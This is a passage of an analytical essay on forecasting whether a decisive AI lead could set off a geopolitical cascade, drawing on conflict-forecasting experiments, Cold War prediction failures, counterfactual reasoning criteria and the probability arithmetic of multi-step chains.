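The rival's decision is the hardest link in a cascade to forecast. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested how well people predict decisions in conflicts. They took real disputes, disguised the names and gave people a description with a list of three to six possible outcomes. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared forecasts from game theorists, students using their own judgement, and students who played the parties and negotiated with one another. The players' decision counted as their forecast. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three more disputes and combined the results.

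| Dispute | Chance | Students | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists want more public money | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players threaten a strike | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| A manufacturer wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telephone company attempts a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers disagree about building new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
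| An employee contests her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses dispute their pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Experts in conflict or in the subject of the dispute were little better than students at forecasting. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that the experts were right 32% of the time and undergraduates 29%. Trying to see the dispute from each party's side didn't help either. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes a test in which 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students considered the roles without acting them out. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%.

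In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) had more success using past cases. They asked experts to list similar conflicts, rate how similar each one was and say which outcome it suggested. An administrator then used a fixed rule to turn these answers into a forecast, so the experts couldn't simply choose their favourite outcome. This raised accuracy from 32% to 46%, and to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Nobody has direct experience of a decisive AI lead, so 46% is the fairer comparison.

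The method also depends on which analogies people choose. When Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called global warming alarm, the statistician Andrew Gelman found the approach appealing but its execution disturbingly flawed (*An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, 2013). An analyst who compares AI with the atomic bomb will get a different forecast from one who compares it with electricity, even if both score their analogies carefully.

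Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, objected to the first study on the grounds that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict than on others. Partly to meet this objection, Green chose three new disputes of types that game theorists had already tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% to 39%, but role-players got 63% on the same disputes. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, thought the original design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. Green acknowledges that none of them seems to have built a formal model, so he had tested game theorists' beliefs rather than the theory itself. He also had only eight disputes.

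These numbers need some adjustment before anyone applies them to a superpower. The 31% figure may be too pessimistic for international crises, because only the Euphrates dispute was between governments and every group beat chance on it. But Green gave participants a short list that included the right answer, and he had usually written it after the dispute ended. A list written beforehand might leave out what the rival actually does, as could easily have happened with China's mineral restrictions.

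The role-play results are the best evidence that a war game can predict a decision. The most common outcome in the role-plays was correct for seven of the eight disputes, while the game theorists' most common prediction was correct for three. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2020) says the method works best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change, as they would in an AI cascade. But the accuracy seems to come from people reacting to each other, so these results give little support to written scenarios or to games with a scripted rival, such as RAND's Two Moonshots.

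### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles around 1960 and 500 a year or two later. Politicians warned that Moscow would use this "missile gap" to intimidate the West or even attack. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, analysts had used new satellite photographs to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had four missiles ready for use, and the United States had dozens.

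American analysts were right about the Soviet lead in rocketry, but they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make and assumed Soviet leaders would order that many. The first Soviet missile was huge and slow to fuel, so Nikita Khrushchev preferred to wait for a better one. He also boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which made the high estimates more believable. A company's announcements could mislead a government judging a rival's progress in AI in the same way.

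A chain reaction did follow, but in the other direction. The United States built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his own weakness. On 19 September, most of the CIA's analysts judged that he was unlikely to take that risk, although their director, John McCone, had suspected it since August. After exaggerating the earlier Soviet build-up, American intelligence mostly underestimated the Soviet missile force through the rest of the 1960s, as Albert Wohlstetter found in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974).

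### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. The actual number was between six and eight at the end of the 1970s and is nine today. The range for the 1970s depends on how one counts India, which had tested a device, and Israel and South Africa, which had not declared any weapons.

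Open Philanthropy, a funder that has examined old long-range forecasts, points out that many are too imprecise to score. Kennedy's forecast is an example, because he spoke only of a possibility. If he meant a 10% chance, the fact that it didn't happen is little evidence that he was wrong.

Sceptics emphasise how slowly nuclear weapons have spread. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that five countries got the bomb in the first 20 years and only five more in the next 40, including South Africa, which later gave it up. It adds that Israel's bomb did not set off a chain reaction among its neighbours. It also worries that predicting a chain reaction could help cause one, by giving governments an excuse to seek the bomb.

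Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, offers a different explanation, which is that the warnings themselves helped to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. According to his *Our War Against Nuclear War* (The Dish, 2014), India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards a nuclear arsenal after China's first test in 1964, but only India got one. He argues that this was largely because American officials knew that one country's bomb could lead to another's, and worked to stop it. From the 1970s the threat of sanctions also discouraged countries that depended on the United States. He thinks this explains why sanctions usually fail once imposed, since by then only the most determined governments are still building a bomb.

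The evidence for Miller's argument is uneven. It is strong for Taiwan, which had a weapons programme that the United States twice forced it to stop. Japan, however, had domestic reasons to stay non-nuclear and might have done so anyway. The argument still changes what counts as a failed prediction. Four of China's neighbours started towards a bomb but only one got it, so whether the prediction failed depends on which of these outcomes was predicted. The same ambiguity affects predictions about Israel's region, where Iraq and Libya later tried to build nuclear weapons, for several reasons, and failed.

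### Falling dominoes

In April 1954 President Eisenhower compared South-East Asia to a row of dominoes. If Indochina became communist, he expected Burma, Thailand, Malaya and Indonesia to be at risk next, with pressure on Japan and Australia after that. Communists won in South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos in 1975, but no other country in the region followed. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, and China attacked Vietnam a few weeks later.

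The CIA's Board of National Estimates had predicted much of this. In June 1964 it told President Johnson that if South Vietnam and Laos fell, probably no other country in the area would quickly become communist, except possibly Cambodia. The government therefore had an accurate forecast of the cascade it fought a war partly to prevent. The Board also thought defeat would seriously damage American prestige, which gave officials another reason to fight.

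Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, defended the war on grounds similar to Miller's. He argued that it gave the rest of the region time to grow richer and more stable, so that by 1975 those countries were less likely to fall to communism. This is plausible for Thailand and Singapore but less so for Indonesia, the largest country in the region, where the army destroyed the communist party in 1965 and 1966 for mainly domestic reasons. Eisenhower's prediction may have been more accurate for 1954 than for 1975, but nobody can test that directly.

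### Whether people over-remember the failures

These three predictions are famous largely because they led governments to spend heavily or fight. A correct prediction of a reaction tends to look obvious afterwards. Many people expected Pakistan to test nuclear weapons once India had, and President Clinton tried hard to dissuade it, but few people now cite the case as a forecasting success. People can also remember successes more than they should, as with the SIGMA games.

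Hardly any experts predicted the cascade of 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within months, each collapse encouraging the next. A list of false alarms leaves out surprises like this, so it makes analysts look more alarmist than they are.

The long-range study is better evidence because Tetlock and colleagues scored every answer, not just the memorable ones. Over 25 years, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by an average of six percentage points and underestimated changes to borders by three. Specialists exaggerated the nuclear danger slightly less than the others, although they had more to gain professionally from doing so. So experts don't seem to predict too much change across the board. Discounting every warning of a cascade because of the missile gap would have made a reader more accurate about nuclear weapons but less accurate about wars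 over territory.

### Forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a leading researcher, gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists to estimate the greatest dangers to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The typical AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster about 0.4%. The two groups debated for four months, with rewards for persuading one another, but neither changed its estimates much.

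By 2025 the institute could score some of the two groups' shorter-range forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2% chance, and specialists 9%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 10% to the results that occurred, compared with 25% for the specialists. The four results aren't independent of one another, but the superforecasters, who had the best record on politics, did worse than the specialists at forecasting the AI progress that would start a cascade.

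The essay *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range answers read "more like opinion polls" than forecasts. That seems fair for the answers about 2100, because nobody can score them for decades. Accuracy on the short-range questions doesn't help much in judging them either, since the institute found little relationship between that accuracy and views about long-run risk.

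The tournament provides only indirect evidence about geopolitics. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear war killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and specialists put it at 8%. Participants mostly considered AI and nuclear weapons separately, so these figures don't show how much an AI lead would raise the risk. The institute would have to ask participants for the probability of war with and without such a lead to find out.

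### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may eventually make such forecasts better than people do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, which takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from data on prices, economies and armed conflict. All the questions are about future events, because a model could have read the answers to older questions during training. In October 2025 superforecasters averaged a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. The best models are now well ahead of those in that comparison, so the gap may already have closed.

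If an AI model matched superforecasters, a government could ask it for thousands of estimates overnight and update them whenever the news changed, while a team of superforecasters can handle perhaps a few dozen questions. But copies of the model would make the same mistakes, just as repeated war games do.

ForecastBench also has many questions that a model can answer by extending a trend, such as whether a price will rise or how many battles a country will record next month. Green's disputes were harder because people had to work out what two opponents would do to each other. A decision in Beijing about a preventive attack would be even harder to forecast, because it might depend on private fears and arguments that are not in any public document.

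## Counterfactual chains and the conditions under which they fail

The claim that an American AI lead would drive China to attack has the same structure as the claim that the Soviet Union would never have built the bomb if Truman had threatened war in 1946. Each starts with an event and leads through a series of consequences to an outcome that nobody has observed. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, points out that predictions made today later become counterfactuals, and that both raise the same problems. Most of the rules scholars have worked out for testing counterfactual claims about the past can also be used on claims about the future.

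Counterfactuals are hard to avoid, even for historians who would rather do without them, such as E. H. Carr, who dismissed them as parlour games. Anyone who says that one thing caused another usually implies that the second probably wouldn't have happened without the first. Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, first published in 1991, observes that political scientists routinely judge causes this way. For example, the claim that Reagan's missile defence programme ended the Cold War is partly a claim about what Gorbachev would have done without it.

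### Rules for testing a counterfactual

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria:

1. Clarity: the writer specifies exactly what changes and what is supposed to result.
2. Logical consistency: the assumptions that link the change to the result fit with one another and with the change itself.
3. Historical consistency: the change alters as few well-established facts as possible.
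4. Theoretical consistency: the linking assumptions agree with well-established theory.
5. Statistical consistency: they also agree with well-established statistical patterns.
6. Projectability: they have implications that someone can check in other, real cases.

Writers often break the second rule without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the 19th century without railways, partly because somebody would have invented the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars would have been able to build railways too.

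The third rule goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) illustrates it with the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The archduke's car stopped in front of his killer because the procession had taken a wrong turn, so a tiny change would have kept him alive. Lebow adds that the kind of change matters more than the number. Several small, realistic changes can be more believable than a single contrived one, such as giving Cleopatra an uglier nose.

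Fearon wanted to keep the chains short as well. In his chapter of Tetlock and Belkin's book, he used cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. An observer can predict the next few steps fairly well, but over many steps small disturbances spread and the pattern becomes irregular. He therefore proposed considering only counterfactuals whose cause and effect are close in time and space. Lebow finds this rule far too restrictive, since a change big enough to be interesting nearly always has several consequences. Steven Weber, another contributor to the book, complained that the rule rewards scholars for varying only the factors they already understand. These are good objections if the aim is to stimulate historians' imaginations, but they have less force for a government deciding whether to act on a prediction, because the government mainly needs to know how far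 it can trust each step.

Even if a change has the expected result, later events can undo it. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish Armada could easily have landed an army in 1588 and conquered England, but that England would have freed itself fairly soon under Spain's next and much weaker king. Levy calls such later events "redirecting counterfactuals". He quotes McGeorge Bundy on the attack at Pleiku in February 1965, which many people consider an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. Bundy compared Pleikus to streetcars, meaning that without this attack, a similar one would soon have occurred.

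### An ultimatum to Moscow in 1946

Suppose Truman had shared General Groves's view that the United States should destroy a hostile country's atomic programme before it became a threat. The usual claim, that the Soviet Union would then have had no bomb, is too vague to test. A clearer version might be that in June 1946, when Washington proposed international control of atomic energy, Truman privately gave Stalin six months to admit inspectors or face bombing, and that as a result the Soviet Union tested no bomb before 1955.

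This version is hard to make logically consistent. Stalin had to find the threat believable, but by the official count the United States had nine bombs at the end of that year, and it was sending its army home. The threat would have been more believable if Truman had first stopped the demobilisation and built more bombs. But that would have given Stalin a long warning, and he could have used it to scatter his laboratories or strengthen his forces in Germany, making the attack less likely to work.

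Historical consistency is a problem too. Levy wouldn't count an option as a small change if leaders had passed it over because they lacked the means or expected a bad reaction at home, and both were true of Truman. By that standard, an ultimatum is not a small change, even though it is only a letter. A counterfactual could change the president instead. James Byrnes came close to being Roosevelt's running mate in 1944, and he hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

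But a different president would have changed much more than one decision. Lebow makes this point with Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election. Nixon would probably have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba, whereas Kennedy chose a blockade. But Nixon would also have been more likely to send American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if Castro had fallen then, there would have been no missiles to bomb. Byrnes, likewise, would have taken office in April 1945, before Germany surrendered, and the world might have looked quite different by the time he wrote his letter in June 1946.

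Theory and statistics don't settle how Stalin would have responded to the ultimatum. Sechser and Fuhrmann's results on nuclear threats conflict with Kroenig's, so a writer can cite whichever suits the story. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could have its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, accepts this and recommends setting out the possible histories that each theory allows. For the ultimatum there would be at least three, in which Stalin gives in, calls the bluff, or signs and then cheats. Presenting them all seems more honest than choosing one, although it doesn't give a single answer.

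The last criterion helps most here. If threats of attack make governments abandon nuclear weapons, such threats should have worked in other cases. Taiwan gave up its programme under American pressure, but it depended on the United States for its security. Iraq did not, and after Israel bombed its programme, Iraq hid it and put more effort into it. Stalin's position was more like Iraq's, and he had far more scientists and territory than Iraq did.

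The claim about 1955 also depends on Stalin complying for nine years. If he had signed, he would still have had his physicists and Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, and he could have restarted the work once American troops had left Europe or a new president had lost interest. An ultimatum might well have delayed the Soviet bomb, but the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

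### The arithmetic of five links

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five links in an AI cascade, from a developer's new capability to the adjustments of third states, has a probability of 0.8 if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

So a chain of five likely steps will probably break somewhere. The result is also very sensitive to small mistakes:

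| Probability of each link | Probability of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |

If one analyst gives each link in a five-link chain a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.9, both would call every link likely, but the second would think the whole chain about three and a half times as probable. Nobody can estimate to within 0.1 the probability that Beijing would respond to a decisive AI lead in a particular way.

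The links in a real chain wouldn't be equally uncertain. If four links each have a probability of 0.95 and the rival's response has a probability of 0.4, the chain still comes to 0.33. An error of 0.1 in either direction in the rival's probability would change the total to 0.24 or 0.41, while lowering one of the strong links to 0.9 would only reduce it to 0.31. An analyst should therefore spend most of the available time on estimating the rival's response.

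The links may also share a cause. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, AI improves abruptly and every link has a probability of 0.95. In the other, it improves gradually and every link has a probability of 0.65. Each link considered by itself still has an average probability of 0.8, but the chain's probability is now

½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.65⁵ = ½ × 0.77 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.44

The total is higher because each link that comes true is evidence of being in the first world, where the next link is more likely. The correct conditional probabilities for the five links are 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. Multiplying these gives the right total, while using 0.8 for every link ignores the evidence from earlier links.

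In a well-known example from August 2015, the American election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver noted that a 50% chance at each stage would give Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but a candidate who had survived the first three stages was clearly stronger than most people had thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should have been put above 50%.

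### Other routes to the same outcome

Lebow once imagined that if Mozart had lived to 65, he would have founded an artistic movement that held back romanticism and nationalism, and there would have been no world wars and no Holocaust. If each of five steps in this story had a 50% chance, the whole story would have a 3% chance. With eight steps, the chance would be under 0.5%. Lebow warns against concluding from such numbers that the wars were inevitable. Any particular alternative history is very improbable, but there are many of them, and some others might also have avoided the wars.

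The same applies to forecasts. Suppose the five-link chain ends with several countries building AI that they control themselves. The chain has a probability of 0.33, and if it breaks, there is a 40% chance that the countries do this anyway for some other reason. The probability of the outcome is then

0.33 + 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.60

Calls for sovereign AI did grow in 2026, partly because Anthropic had suspended a model that foreign customers were using. No rival state had to respond to anything first. Someone who correctly rejected the five-link chain as too improbable could easily have made the mistake of concluding that these calls would not grow.

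This mistake is common in arguments about AI risk, and both sides can make it. A sceptic may multiply the probabilities of ten doubtful steps to get a tiny probability of war, even though the steps describe only one way a war could begin. Someone who is worried may describe one vivid route to war and treat doubts about one step as doubts about a detail, even though every route might need that step. For example, an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI requires somebody to have the monopoly, however the crisis starts.

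### How people judge detailed stories

Adding a detail to a prediction often makes it more convincing, even though it can never make it more probable. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

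The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be three times as likely. Each analyst saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself, but the two groups' estimates were inconsistent. Poland had been under martial law since the previous December, and an invasion gave the analysts a reason for a break in relations that they might not have thought of otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people start from how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and then don't lower that number enough to allow for the chance that the cause won't occur. The analysts made a similar but smaller error about oil, giving a 30% fall in American consumption a 0.22% chance and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices a 0.36% chance.

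*AI 2027* and other scenarios in which each event explains the next are likely to produce this error. A reader convinced by a story of a stolen model and a crisis over Taiwan may judge it more probable than a crisis over Taiwan from any cause.

Philip Tetlock found a related problem when people consider many stories. In research for *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts about possible futures for Canada and Japan, then broke the possibilities down into more specific scenarios, which is known as unpacking. The experts found so many of the scenarios plausible that their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many ideas had forecast better in the rest of his study, but here they inflated their estimates the most, presumably because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

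Unpacking also affects judgements about the past. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis had been. They gave one group no alternatives, a second group three points at which events could have gone differently, and a third group the same three points with arguments for why each was plausible. The more the experts had read about alternatives, the less inevitable they thought the outcome was. Experts also saw more room for other outcomes when asked at what point every more violent ending had become impossible than when asked at what point a peaceful ending had become inevitable, though the two questions are logically equivalent.

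Lebow regards the effect as useful, because people who know how something turned out tend to forget how uncertain it once was. He may be right, but nobody knows how likely a nuclear war was in October 1962, so the experiment can't show whether the third group was more accurate than the first or had overcorrected. A simple partial check for forecasts is to make the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 100%.

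Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the first error. When they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second a higher number. The share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when they instead estimated how many men out of 100 fit each description. A forecaster could similarly imagine 100 versions of the next decade, count those in which one state gains a decisive lead, and then count how many of those include an attack.

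### Where chains fail

An analyst can carefully judge every listed response to a chip control and still leave out the one that matters most, such as China's restrictions on minerals. People tend to divide all the probability among the options in front of them, so the missing option gets none. If each of five links in a chain has a one in ten chance of producing something nobody listed, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will.

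Rivals also look ahead and change their plans. In work that Levy discusses, Lebow argued that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making a world war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders could have foreseen this too, and would have had every reason to start a war before then. The more convincing Lebow's forecast is, the stronger Germany's motive to prevent it. A forecast that China will keep falling further behind has the same weakness, because Chinese leaders could also foresee that outcome and act to prevent it.

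Sometimes the rival's adjustment cancels the change completely. The historian Niall Ferguson suggested that a larger German army might have prevented the First World War by making Germany feel secure. Lebow objects that if France and Russia had each added half as many soldiers as Germany, the German generals would have felt no more secure than before.

Secrecy makes the rival's reasoning hard to know even afterwards. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein spent years searching archives in four countries and interviewing former officials for a book about Cold War crises, and still found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's most important decisions. Khrushchev had told different officials whatever he thought they wanted to hear. Evidence that came out in the Gorbachev era suggests that he sent missiles to Cuba secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and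 feared that the US Navy would stop the ships. Kennedy had believed that Khrushchev sent them because he doubted that resolve. A forecaster has less evidence than Lebow and Stein had, and must also allow for deliberate bluffing.

When there are no comparable past cases, forecasters have to rely mostly on theory. Levy counts very few reliable laws in international relations, and most of the theories are contested. Forecasters may then treat a political conviction as if it were a statistical pattern. According to Lebow, the expansionist theory of Soviet foreign policy was so popular during the Cold War that American policymakers and scholars accepted weak counterfactuals that agreed with it. No state has ever faced a rival with superintelligence, so a forecaster who is sure that China would submit, or that it would attack, is probably relying more on a view of China than on evidence about AI.

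A forecast can change the behaviour it describes. Miller argues that American warnings about nuclear proliferation did this. Suppose analysts tell two rival governments that a crisis over AI has a 30% chance of leading to war because neither side could tell an accident from an attack. The governments set up a hotline, and the chance falls to 10%. The analysts were right, but they will look alarmist if they are scored on whether war breaks out. A warning can also make war more likely, if it persuades a government that war is coming and that it should strike first.

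Small differences can determine the outcome when a decision has a threshold. In the model of a declining state, a difference in the cost of war too small for any intelligence agency to measure can determine whether the state attacks. Small differences can also decide real events. In Lebow's account, the Duke of Alba fell ill in 1572 while his army was besieging the Dutch town of Haarlem. His inexperienced son took command, refused the town's offer to surrender on terms, and prolonged the Dutch revolt. A forecaster could have understood Spanish strategy perfectly and still failed to predict this. Near a threshold, forecasters may only be able to say that both outcomes are quite likely.

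### Where chains hold up

Counterfactuals can be dependable when each link is a routine process for which there is plenty of evidence. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, the agency asked a team to work out how it could have caught him earlier. The team imagined different security procedures and checked which would have exposed him. It knew Ames's habits and his Soviet handlers' methods in detail, and each chain had only a step or two.

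Counterfactual estimates are also more reliable when they cover many cases, because errors about individual cases mostly cancel out. To estimate the ages of the British men who died because of the First World War, the historian Jay Winter used prewar life insurance records to work out how many men in each age group would have died in peacetime, then compared this with how many did die. Nobody could have said which individuals would have survived, but peacetime death rates change slowly enough to estimate the totals. Forecasts of how much electricity a group of data centres will need have the same advantage, but forecasts of one leader's decision don't.

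A link is also more reliable if it doesn't depend on who is in charge. Frank Harvey studied Al Gore's beliefs and likely advisers, public opinion, and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too if he had won the 2000 presidential election. Many people dispute this conclusion, but Levy praises the method. A forecaster can use it by replacing Xi Jinping or the American president with a plausible successor and checking whether the prediction changes. A decision to bomb data centres might change with the leader, but China's effort to make its own advanced chips probably wouldn't, because it began before Xi took office and serves several Chinese interests.

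Physical limits make it fairly safe to predict that some things won't happen. A country that can't build a chip factory in less than two years won't catch up in six months by building one, whatever its leaders want. It might still catch up through theft or better algorithms, so the prediction rules out only catching up by building a factory.

### Better practice

Most of these problems get worse the further ahead a forecast looks, so the simplest improvement is to shorten the forecast. An analyst who wants to know whether an AI lead could cause a war in the 2030s can start by forecasting how Beijing will respond to one export rule in the next six months. The result will come soon enough to test the analyst's understanding of Beijing, though it won't settle the larger question.

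Even a rough base rate is the natural starting point for each link. Governments have considered attacking rivals' nuclear programmes far more often than they have attacked them, which is a reason to start with a low probability for an attack on data centres and raise it only on specific evidence. If two sets of past cases give very different rates, the forecaster can calculate the chain's probability with each and report the range.

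Conditional forecasts estimate each link in a chain separately, which shows where people disagree. Two analysts might both put the chance of war at 5%, one because she doubts that anyone will get a decisive lead and the other because he doubts that China would attack if someone did. News of a breakthrough would raise her estimate more than his.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed this idea in *Conditional Trees* (2024). A conditional tree starts with a distant outcome and branches into nearer events that would change its probability. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a war over AI by 2040 at 5%. They think there is a 20% chance that the American lead will exceed 18 months by 2029. If it does, they would raise the chance of war to 15%, and if it doesn't, they would lower it to 2.5%. The numbers are consistent, because

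0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%

The lead is worth watching in this case because either answer would change the forecast a good deal. If the two figures had been 6% and 4.75%, they would still average 5%, but the answer would hardly change the forecast.

The institute interviewed 24 people, mostly AI specialists, about which near-term events would most change their minds on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters judged how informative the resulting questions were. On average, those with answers by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on existing forecasting sites. The result is encouraging, but the measure depends on how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody will know for decades whether those changes would make them more accurate. The study was also about extinction, so the method still needs to be tested on questions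 about rival states.

A conditional forecast doesn't show that the first event causes the second. The American lead might grow because a crisis over Taiwan had cut off China's chips, and that crisis could lead to war even if the lead had no effect. Virmajoki uses an everyday example to show that the outcome can depend on why the first event happened. If his kitchen had no oatmeal because his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread, but if he hadn't gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. A government deciding whether to extend its lead should therefore ask what would happen if the lead grew for a particular reason, such as a research breakthrough with no new export controls.

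Forecasters can guard against overlooking routes to an outcome by working backwards from it. One group could list ways a war might begin without an AI lead, while another estimates the probability of the chain that starts with one. They should leave some probability for causes that neither group thought of, and check that the probabilities don't add up to more than 100%.

They should also choose their indicators before the events and write down how much each result would change their minds. Otherwise they could easily treat every development as confirmation, or keep postponing a prediction that hasn't come true. The best indicators are events that would be much more likely in one world than in the other. In the example with two equally likely worlds, seeing one link come true would raise the probability of abrupt AI progress only from 50% to 59%. An event four times as likely in the abrupt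 world as in the gradual one would raise it to 80%. A sudden, sustained jump in the rate at which the leading laboratory's own models improve might be such an event, if outsiders could measure it and had agreed beforehand how large a jump would count.
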